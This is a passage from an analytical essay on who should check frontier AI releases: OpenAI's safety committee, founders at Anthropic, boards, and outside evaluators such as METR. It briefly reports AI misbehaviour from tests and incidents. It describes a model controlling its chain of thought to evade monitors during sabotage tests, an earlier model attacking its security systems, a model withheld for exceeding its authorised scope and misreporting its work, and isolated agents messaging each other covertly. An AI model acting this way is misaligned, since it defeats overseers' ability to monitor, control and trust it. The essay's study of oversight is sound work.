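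OpenAI would find these commitments harder to drop than an ordinary company policy, because it needs California's written consent to end the memorandum and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it. But the memorandum does seem to allow changes to the committee's authority. The Foundation has to give the attorney general advance notice of a material change, but the memorandum doesn't expressly require it to get permission.

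### Who decides at OpenAI

Accounts of who has the final say at OpenAI appear to conflict. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the decision and the committee oversees it. As late as November 2026, Stokel-Walker described the chief executive or his delegate as deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The board can reverse that decision. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, described a "pretty active role" for the committee, with a right to control safety procedures and halt releases. A reader could easily take this to mean that the committee makes the decision.

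Both accounts are right, because they describe different steps. The chief executive or his delegate decides that a model is ready, and the committee can then stop the release. Nothing in the memorandum lets the chief executive overrule the committee if it does, so the committee has the final say when it wants to refuse a release. If the committee does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands under the framework.

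Some of the confusion comes from the framework's age. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, six months before the agreements with the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that it still did not reflect the new corporate structure or the committee's power to require safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has not replaced the older framework, since OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices. The memorandum is the better guide to what the committee can do, because a company's own policy should not be able to cancel a power that the company has promised two attorneys general it will preserve.

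If directors hold a standing veto, a release goes ahead unless they act to stop it, whereas if their approval is required, the release waits until they give it. The two arrangements produce the same result when directors are well informed and agree, but different results when they are poorly informed or divided.

| Situation | Standing veto | Required approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the directors about the release | It goes ahead | It waits |
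| Four directors split two against two | It goes ahead | It waits |
| A director wants data that will arrive after the launch date | It goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it | It waits unless a majority votes to approve it |

Ties alone can make required approval much stricter than a veto. Suppose four directors decide by majority, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose a release. At least three oppose it in five of the 16 equally likely ways they can vote, so a veto stops the release 31% of the time. They tie in another six, which also stops the release if their approval is required, for a total of 69%. Real directors influence one another and will tie less often, so the true gap is probably smaller.

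Requiring approval also makes management responsible for informing directors, since it can't launch a model until it has shown them its evidence. Directors who only have a veto may have to find out for themselves that there is something to stop. But a company with several releases a month would send its directors many requests, most of them routine, and they would soon vote yes out of habit. A sensible compromise would be to require approval for the first model at each new level of capability and rely on a veto for the rest.

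OpenAI may already have something like required approval. The phrase "effective approval right" suggests this, and the California Attorney General's memorandum describes the right as consistent with the company's practice before the restructuring. But "effective" could also mean that a veto amounts to an approval right in practice. The unpublished contract presumably specifies which meaning is correct.

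### What the committee is known to have done

The best public evidence about the committee's conduct is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, he told the court that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for information or more data before a "final review", and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

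Kolter's mention of a final review suggests that at least some models go before the committee ahead of launch, whatever the contract requires. His testimony also supports the claim that questions have more effect when the people asking them can stop a launch, since most of the delays he described came from questions and not from formal requests. But he was describing his own committee's work, and the public account leaves out which models were delayed, for how long and what changed as a result. The delays could include anything from a two-day wait for missing results to a two-month wait for a new safeguard.

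The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 was a harder case, because the *Preparedness Framework* specified no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain notes that the company had not done so when it designated Astra Critical. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but there were few criteria in the framework for assessing them.

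The evidence was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also ran simulated tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

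However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it added more monitoring to the public version. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that not observing failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings.

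OpenAI thus had a model that seemed better behaved than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. No threshold settles whether that trade is acceptable, so it was a good question for a committee that can look beyond the thresholds. It is not publicly clear whether the committee considered it. *Path to Astra* and the *Safety overview* explain the company's reasoning without mentioning the committee or the board. Under the 2024 reform, executives should have briefed the committee on Astra's evaluations. The committee may have asked for some of the delays to Astra that OpenAI reported, or it may just as easily have heard the briefing and raised no objection.

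The public record on GPT-6.1 Astra is just as limited. On 28 September, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention any role for the committee or the board. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

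If OpenAI's staff rejected GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached the directors, the company stopped the release without a board veto. But the staff may have rejected it because they expected the committee to do so, or the committee may have stopped it and left Jain to explain the decision. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and each possibility would support a different conclusion about whether a board committee needs the final say.

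### Whether directors can judge a release they approved

Directors who approve a release have a motive to defend it later, though probably a weaker one than directors who wrote the plan would have. OpenAI's committee faces this risk because its members receive both the evaluations before a release and the monitoring reports after it.

Supporters of giving the committee the final say can answer that somebody has to decide, and that a chief executive who approves a release has the same motive to defend it as the committee would, plus a financial one. That is a good reason to prefer the committee to the chief executive, but the company still loses an uninvolved judge when the committee takes part in the decision.

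A more useful reply is to change what happens after the vote. The committee could approve a release for 90 days, after which the approval would lapse unless directors renewed it on new evidence. Directors could then withdraw a model by declining to renew, without declaring that they had been wrong to approve it. The company could also ask directors who had not voted, or outside evaluators, to review the model after release, though a small board may not have enough directors to spare.

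A standing veto interferes less with directors' later judgment of a release, because directors who let a release go ahead are less committed to it than directors who voted for it. Requiring the committee's approval gives it more control over the launch but makes it harder for the same directors to judge the results fairly, which is another reason to require approval only for a few important models.

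### Harm before release

A check at release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during training or internal use, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's employees made a series of safety decisions in the weeks around the incident, including how quickly to resume testing after a partial repair, and that the public doesn't know whether the committee heard about any of them.

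Fear of a veto might make staff more careful during training, since a record of bad behaviour could lead the committee to block the launch. This can only work for models the company plans to release, and the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was not one of them.

OpenAI's committee formally has some authority over earlier stages. The California Attorney General's memorandum covers safety practices in both "model development and deployment", and the approval right seems to extend to both. But the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release. Whether the committee could order the company to stop a training run may depend on how OpenAI interprets "safety and security", which OpenAI had not publicly explained when Not For Private Gain raised the issue in September.

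The obvious remedy is to give the committee a say at earlier points. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had paused while it tightened security. It also required Astra-based models to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before it made them widely available to employees as coding agents. The restart, or the first internal use of a Critical model, could have required a committee's approval. OpenAI prepared for the restart over several weeks, so part-time directors would have had time to consider it, which they would not have in an emergency.

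Each additional checkpoint would leave the directors less time for the others. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to supporting the committee's oversight. Without technical staff of its own, the committee has to rely on the company's teams to tell it which training runs deserve its attention. The Foundation could get staff through the memorandum, which obliges the company to supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

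## The view that the check should lie with founders or with outside bodies

More checkpoints help only if directors can use them well. Some critics think they can't, because people who spend a few days a year on a company will never understand frontier AI well enough to judge it. Some of these critics would leave the decisions to founders and executives, who know the technology. Others want auditors, evaluators and regulators outside the company to do the checking.

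### Why part-time directors struggle to monitor a company

The main academic support for this pessimism is about large companies in general. In *Are Boards Designed to Fail?*, Boivie, Bednar and colleagues (2016) reviewed almost 300 studies of how well boards monitor management. Research on boards usually asks whether directors have the right incentives and skills. Boivie and colleagues assumed that they do, and asked whether a group of such outsiders could obtain, process and share enough information. They concluded that boards of most large companies are unlikely to manage this, at least if they are expected to monitor continuously.

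They identified ten barriers, which they sorted into three levels in an article for FM magazine, *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (2016).

| Level | Barriers to monitoring |
|---|---|
| Individual director | Demands of other jobs; complexity of those jobs; how little they resemble the company's work |
| Board as a group | Large size; infrequent meetings; diversity of members; habits of deference; a powerful chief executive |
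| Company | Size; complexity |

Directors get much of their information from the chief executive, who may also influence the agenda and the choice of new directors. Many have demanding jobs elsewhere, often in another industry, which limits how much they can absorb before a meeting. They also share information badly, because they meet too rarely to know each other well and many see their role as supporting the chief executive. Three directors may have the same doubt about a plan and keep quiet, each unaware that the other two share it. A diverse board considers more options but can take longer to build trust.

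The researchers used General Electric as an example. In 2015 it had revenue of $117 billion, more than 300,000 employees and businesses ranging from aviation to water treatment, and its part-time directors attended 13 board meetings. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016), the researchers wrote that some companies may be "too big to monitor".

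The two barriers at company level are probably lower at frontier AI companies. Anthropic, for example, has about 5,300 employees and sells much less varied products than General Electric did. Other barriers are higher, because few experienced directors have ever trained or tested a large model, and what they learned at one meeting may be out of date by the next.

Boivie and colleagues were more hopeful about what they call "punctuated events", such as replacing a chief executive or buying another company. Directors can set other work aside for a few weeks to concentrate on one decision, but they could not do that all year. Boivie told Carrier Management, in *How effective is a board of directors at overseeing company executives?* (2016), that boards could still be relied on to dismiss the chief executive of a company doing very poorly, and that directors could give useful strategic advice,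 but he didn't expect them to monitor executives between crises.

### Nine launches and six meetings

Whether a model release can be an event of this kind depends partly on how often releases happen. Press reports and company documents show at least nine Anthropic launches in 2026 by 9 November: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2. According to Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025), the median S&P 500 board met six times a year, and the average was 7.1. A board on the median schedule would have met about five times by 9 November.

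If the six meetings are evenly spaced, a question that comes up between them waits a month, on average, for the next one. Committees meet somewhat more often, with audit committees averaging 8.1 meetings, but a safety committee that met as often would still have fewer meetings than Anthropic had launches. Directors can call extra meetings, but they have to know that they need one.

Launches are also only the deployment decisions that outsiders can see. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic had to decide who inside the company could use each one and for what.

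Given these numbers, a board can't study every model closely, but it could study a few. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it judged the model so powerful at cybersecurity, and directors could reasonably have spent two weeks on that decision. They could have left Haiku 5.5, from the company's line of smaller models, to the staff. As with training runs, though, directors will usually depend on management to tell them which launches need close study.

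Boivie and colleagues suggested changing boards rather than giving up on them. They proposed recruiting more retired executives, who have time, and training directors to work as a group. They also proposed adding more insiders, so that the chief executive is no longer the board's only source of inside knowledge. One of them, Ruth Aguilera, goes further in Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?*, asking whether some directors should do nothing except assess management. Their review therefore supports narrowing the board's job more clearly than it supports moving the check to founders or outside bodies.

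### The case for founders

Founders don't face most of the barriers in the table. They work at the company full time, they built the product, and they don't need a board paper to learn what a model can do. Their defenders add that founders with enough votes can resist investors. If directors answer to shareholders who want growth, they could lose their seats over a costly safety delay. A founder who controls the vote can accept the delay and a lower share price.

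Anthropic makes the case for founders in its prospectus, which describes the company's seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Together they direct 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects most of the board. As evidence that they will put the mission first, the company says it chose not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, so that it could use the computing capacity for research and safety. The founders have also pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity.

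The restricted release of Mythos Preview is better evidence than Anthropic's decision not to offer an image generator. Anthropic had a finished product that customers wanted, and it limited access for safety reasons. Leaving out image generation freed scarce computing capacity for products that were already selling, so it may have been good business as well.

Defenders of founder control can also question what independent boards have achieved. Gill Whitehead criticises founder control in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, but she acknowledges that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. An outsider can easily verify that most of a board's directors are independent, but can learn little from that about whether they would recognise a disaster in time.

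Other founders have secured control with fewer safeguards. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gives Elon Musk and other insiders shares with ten votes each, and Whitehead reports that this gives Musk a clear majority of the votes. SpaceX also planned to use stock-exchange exemptions for "controlled companies", which would let it operate without an independent board or pay committee. Meta and Alphabet pioneered the model in which founders own a minority of the shares but keep most of the votes.

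Anthropic's arrangement spreads power more widely than Musk's. Four of the seven founders have to agree before they can use their joint vote, so one founder changing their mind wouldn't redirect the company. They have stayed together for five years, which is reassuring if the reason is mutual trust, but less so if it's that they rarely disagree.

The argument from market pressure also assumes that the founder is the cautious one. A founder with a controlling vote can delay a model when shareholders are impatient, but can also release one over their concerns. According to Reuters, Meta pushed back for years against activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject. The activists might have lost the votes at those meetings even without the founder's control, but his control made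 it easier to ignore investors who were asking for more caution.

### What founders have at stake

A knowledgeable founder still has a financial interest in the outcome. Each of Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth more than $20 billion after the company's stock-market debut, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), an NPR report republished by Head Topics. If a six-month safety delay took 10% off the share price, a founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $2 billion on paper.

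The charity pledge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the founder gives away 80% of the shares, only $400 million of the loss would come out of money he meant to keep, which weakens his selfish motive for a release. But the other $1.6 billion would have gone to causes he cares about, and if he hopes to do a lot of good with it, he could sincerely believe that a delay would harm people the money could have helped.

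Dividing the vote among seven founders doesn't help much here either. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding at between 241 million and 246 million shares. They may well disagree about whether a model is safe, but they would all lose a similar amount from a fall in the share price.

Anthropic warns investors that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Critics take this as an admission that the arrangement depends on trusting the founders. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a commentary piece, argues that public shareholders must have faith that the founders will always do the right thing. It also says these shareholders will have "zero voice", which is an exaggeration, because they can vote but can't outvote the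 founders.

The founders' promises about pace are harder to assess. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. In an interview the same day, reported in WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, he compared AI-assisted development to a car that used to go 60 miles per hour and can now go 200. He suggested that Anthropic might drive it at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build the model in the right way.

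Even at 90, the car is going 50% faster than before. Outside researchers had by then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This doesn't show that Amodei broke a promise, since Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone. But investors and the public could compare his words with the estimate only because Anthropic had let outside researchers measure its progress.

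### The case for outside reviewers

The number comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is probably the best example so far of what outside reviewers can do. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on the single question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw data on training and computing capacity, looked at test results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

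METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its broader estimate of the speed-up in well-defined tasks was about two times, though it thought this could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

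Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not launched. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from a jump at Mythos.

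In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. A director who heard the figure in a presentation might not have known to question it.

Full-time outside experts avoid several of the barriers that Boivie and colleagues describe. They don't have another company to run, they know the field, and they can keep working between board meetings. Boivie and colleagues recommended other mechanisms for routine monitoring. Boivie told Carrier Management that protecting consumers was more a job for legislation and government than for boards, because directors have to consider only shareholders. That reason is weaker for Anthropic's directors and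 OpenAI's safety committee, who also have duties to the public.

But outside reviewers still depend on what the company shows them. METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 was much more limited than its eleven-week assessment. METR (2026) tested the model before release under an unpaid agreement, with 10 business days of access and five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR signed off on the final text. METR didn't set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, and it didn't assess whether the model was aligned. Ten days may be enough to catch a large jump in ability, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe, and METR did not claim otherwise.

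The longer assessment had a different weakness. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them rested on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

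McCandlish's argument is plausible, and it poses a problem for anyone who wants the public to judge AI developers. Paul Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". METR's assessment only partly meets that standard, because outsiders can verify that a competent organisation reached a conclusion but can't check most of the best evidence for it. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than it would like.

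Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem of brief access. In September, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside Anthropic and other AI companies. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that this is the only part of Amodei's plan for slower development that Anthropic will carry out alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. METR's assessment began earlier and is separate from Anthropic's scheme, though McCandlish called the assessment a good illustration of why evaluators are useful.

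An evaluator who is at the company every week could notice that staff had dropped an inconvenient test or had started using a new model more widely than planned. A visitor with ten days of access would probably miss both. But over time, embedded evaluators may come to depend on the goodwill of the people they assess. Under a voluntary scheme, the company also decides whom to admit, and could presumably decline to renew the access of an evaluator it found too difficult.

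A law could make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit by giving them a right of access, stopping companies from editing their findings, and having someone else choose the auditors. Regulators would then have to understand the information they received, and Whitehead thinks the release of Mythos Preview showed that they were already struggling to keep up. ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so for now US federal policy lets companies decide whether to allow much of the outside checking.

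### Who acts on an outside finding

Even an excellent reviewer may have no power to change anything. Alongside its assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted by thezvi. She said that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

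METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. Anthropic had released at least two more models by then, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Outside review can be slow too, and a careful finding about July may be of little use in assessing the model that staff are using in November.

METR could publish its view, but it couldn't order Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed, stop a training run or add a safeguard. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under its policy. Anthropic would therefore decide for itself whether METR was right. Anthropic invited the scrutiny, and this arrangement may work well, but it is a weak check when the reviewer and the executives disagree.

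A regulator could settle such a disagreement if it had the legal power and the staff. Customers and investors can put pressure on a company, but they see only the redacted version. Directors are better placed than any of these outsiders because they could read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public without exposing it to competitors, question METR's researchers and the company's staff separately, and instruct the chief executive to act as if the threshold had been crossed until someone showed that it hadn't.

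This arrangement also suits what boards do well, if Boivie and colleagues are right. Outside evaluators would monitor the company continuously and occasionally alert directors that it may have crossed a particular threshold. A director can't follow research week by week, but she can spend several days examining whether the company has crossed that threshold once someone she trusts has alerted her.

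To make that work, evaluators would need to report to the directors and management at the same time. The company and the evaluators could also agree beforehand which findings oblige the board to meet within, say, 48 hours. Otherwise executives would decide when a warning was serious enough to pass on, and directors would again depend on the chief executive for information. The list of such findings would have to be short, because if evaluators called an urgent meeting every fortnight, directors would be doing the continuous monitoring they are bad at.

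Christiano seems to see a need for people both inside and outside the companies. In the same statement in which he asked the world to judge developers from outside, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety committee, where he would have a vote on the company's response to risks that an outside critic would not have. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He didn't think the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

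Under founder control, a director who acts on an evaluator's warning may have to defy the person who can remove her. At Anthropic, the trust gives most directors some protection. At SpaceX, Musk has most of the votes, so reporting a problem at xAI to the board may in practice mean an evaluator is reporting it to Musk.

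## What directors are told before and after a release

Directors can act only on what they know, and management controls most of that information. Executives write the board papers, choose who presents them, and decide which events to report between meetings. A committee with formal power to make the final decision on a release can therefore have very little influence over it.

### Formal and real authority

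*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to make a decision, from "real authority", effective control over it. The paper models a superior and a subordinate, and gives a board and its management as one example.

The subordinate studies several possible projects and recommends one. The superior can study them too, but this takes time and she may learn nothing. If she does learn what each project is worth, she picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate recommended. If she doesn't, she accepts his recommendation, because some projects are very bad and she might do worse by choosing blindly. He then has real authority over the decision, even though she keeps the formal authority.

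Suppose the superior learns the projects' values with probability E and the subordinate learns them with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his is worth a fraction α of that to her on average. Her expected gain is E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B, minus the cost of her research. The first term covers the decisions she really controls, and the second those he controls. The closer α is to 1, the more their aims agree and the less she gains by checking.

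A veto can do little when directors don't learn enough to recognise most bad proposals. If five of every 50 proposals are bad and directors learn enough to recognise one of the five, they stop that one and the other four go ahead.

Outsiders cannot judge a board's oversight from the number of proposals it refuses. A board that stops one proposal in 50 may be missing many bad ones, or it may be catching every bad proposal because its managers make only one in 50. The two formal requests for delay that Zico Kolter described in court are compatible with either explanation.

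Directors who can't assess a proposal may still be right to approve it, depending on how much harm a bad one does. In the example, 45 good proposals go ahead for every four bad ones. Approval makes sense on average if the harm from a bad release is less than about 11 times the benefit of a good one. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, directors who know this little should refuse until they know more. Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project is worth something to the superior, which may not be true of a dangerous model.

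Aghion and Tirole also identify conditions that weaken a superior's real authority, including having too much to oversee, having to decide urgently, and being able to intervene only if others all agree. Part-time directors could easily face the first two in the week of a launch. They remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually run out of time and have to rubber-stamp the company's annual report. A safety committee that first hears of a model when the evaluation report arrives is in much the same position.

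More checking has a drawback, though. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, and he may also tell his superior less.

### Why a stricter board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this second problem. In the model, the board both advises the chief executive and monitors him, where monitoring means being willing to impose a different project from the one he wants. He likes advice but dislikes interference. The board advises and monitors better when it is well informed, but it depends on him for much of its information.

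In the model, as set out in an earlier version of the article (Adams and Ferreira 2005), shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the company's options and decides whether to share it. Next, the board gathers its own information and chooses how closely to monitor him. Finally, the board either succeeds in imposing its preferred project or leaves the choice to him and gives advice.

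When the chief executive decides what to share with the board, he weighs the better advice he would get against the greater chance that the board will take the decision away from him. A more independent board monitors him more closely, so beyond a certain degree of independence he keeps the information to himself. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board that interferes less, because he will share more with it.

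To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a company has 100 serious problems over several years. The chief executive tells a friendly board about 80 of them, and it insists on changes in response to half, or 40. He tells a strict board about only 30, and it insists on changes in response to all of them. The friendly board acts on more problems. But if the strict board learned about another 40 from someone other than the chief executive, it would act on 70.

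A company could also separate the board's advisory and monitoring roles. Adams and Ferreira compare a single board with the two-tier system in some European countries, where a supervisory board monitors and a management board runs the company. If different people advise and monitor the chief executive, he can ask for advice without giving his monitors information they could use against him. They suggest that committees can partly separate the roles within a single board. In their model, though, a single board achieves the best result for shareholders more often than a two-tier system does.

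OpenAI separates the roles only partly, because many directors sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. The safety committee's chair learns more by attending the company's board meetings, but if Adams and Ferreira are right, his presence may make executives more guarded.

Some evidence supports the model. In *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, Adams (2009) surveyed all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of listed companies in Sweden, and 628 responded. Directors who said the chief executive often asked for their advice felt better informed by management. Those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they took less part in boardroom discussion. The survey can't establish whether the requests for advice or the better information came first, because chief executives may ask for advice from directors they already trust.

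On average, the directors in the survey agreed that management gave them enough information. This is only mildly reassuring, since directors can't easily notice that they are missing information they have never heard of. Adams also cites research by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, who found that companies performed worse after adding outside directors when information about the company was hard to get. Information about frontier AI companies is probably hard to get too.

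Baldenius and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, add that a chief executive may be able to entrench himself by choosing complex projects, which widen his information advantage. Training a frontier model can have that effect even if nobody chose to do it for that reason.

Adams and Ferreira ask what is best for shareholders, who can tolerate a few bad projects in exchange for better advice. Their analysis does not show that a friendly board is right for a company whose mistakes could harm the public. Their model is more useful here as a warning that adding independent directors may reduce the information the board receives unless it also gets its own sources.

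### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2022 and 2023

The best-documented case is that of the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Much of the detail comes from Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its executives of abandoning its founding purpose. Several former directors and executives testified under oath in spring 2026.

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, reports that Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. The Daily Journal cites her testimony as one example of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

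Toner had given part of this account on a podcast in 2024, so the trial mostly added sworn testimony and a second witness. According to Particle News, Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, criticised the failure to notify the board before the launch. Her evidence needs some caution because she has children with Musk, and Local News Matters (2026) describes their relationship as close and complicated. But she agrees with Toner on this point, and Toner's account doesn't depend on hers.

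The launch of ChatGPT changed OpenAI's commercial position and the pace of the whole industry, which are strategic matters for any board. Management could say in its defence that ChatGPT did not look like a major release, because it ran on a close relative of models that outside developers could already use and OpenAI called it a research preview. Executives may have thought they were launching a new interface for an existing technology. A rule that management must tell directors about opening a system to the general public would have covered the launch, which a rule about new models might have missed.

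The second dispute concerns safety approvals. OpenAI's deployment safety board, which evaluated risky releases, was an internal group, not a committee of directors. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through this group. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she said the statement was false. Tasha McCauley, another former director, gave similar testimony about the GPT-4 Turbo model.

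Murati said that Altman misled her, not the board. But directors would probably have asked her, as chief technology officer, whether a model had passed its safety review. If she had believed Altman's statement, she would have repeated it to them in good faith. Directors who want to know whether a review took place should therefore ask for the reviewers' written decision, because a verbal assurance may have passed through several people.

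Murati also said that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. A director can discover such inconsistency only by hearing from several people separately. Murati had supported Altman's return in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart, so it is hard to dismiss her as someone who simply wanted him gone.

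A deployment of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Management can easily leave a limited deployment in one country out of a board paper, particularly before the main launch. But a small deployment can reveal whether staff follow the safety process when there is little publicity, and directors would benefit from hearing if they didn't.

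According to the same article, McCauley was concerned that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. The non-profit board had no shareholders behind it and few staff of its own, so it had to rely heavily on the chief executive to be candid. McCauley also discussed a claim that Altman, speaking to another director, had misrepresented her intentions about removing Toner from the board. Directors who regularly speak to each other without the chief executive can check a claim like that with a phone call.

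Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had the inside knowledge that Toner and McCauley lacked. He testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Boivie and colleagues recommended having an insider on the board as a second source of information. Sutskever may have shared some of his concerns earlier, but his testimony suggests that such an insider may take a long time to speak up against the person who runs the company.

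DW reports that Altman, under cross-examination by Musk's lawyer, called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and said he did not think he had misled people in business. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor to his own AI company. An earlier internal investigation, which OpenAI concluded in March 2024, had found that Altman's behaviour did not require his removal.

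On 18 May 2026, the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with his board. The testimony strongly supports the claim that directors were not told about ChatGPT in advance. It is weaker evidence of why they were not told, because the main witnesses had fallen out with Altman and were describing events from more than two years earlier.

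Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert witness on non-profit governance, to assume the truth of an allegation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reports. His answer is not evidence that the allegation is true. But his reasoning holds even for a release that does no harm, since directors have to rely on the same person's word about the next one.

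### The Hugging Face attack

In 2022 and 2023, the complaint was that OpenAI's chief executive did not pass information on to the board. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 raises a different problem, because OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs but did not understand how serious they were.

The dates below come from Not For Private Gain and, for 11 to 20 July, from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

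| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that should have been isolated from each other begin exchanging messages on an improvised internal board |
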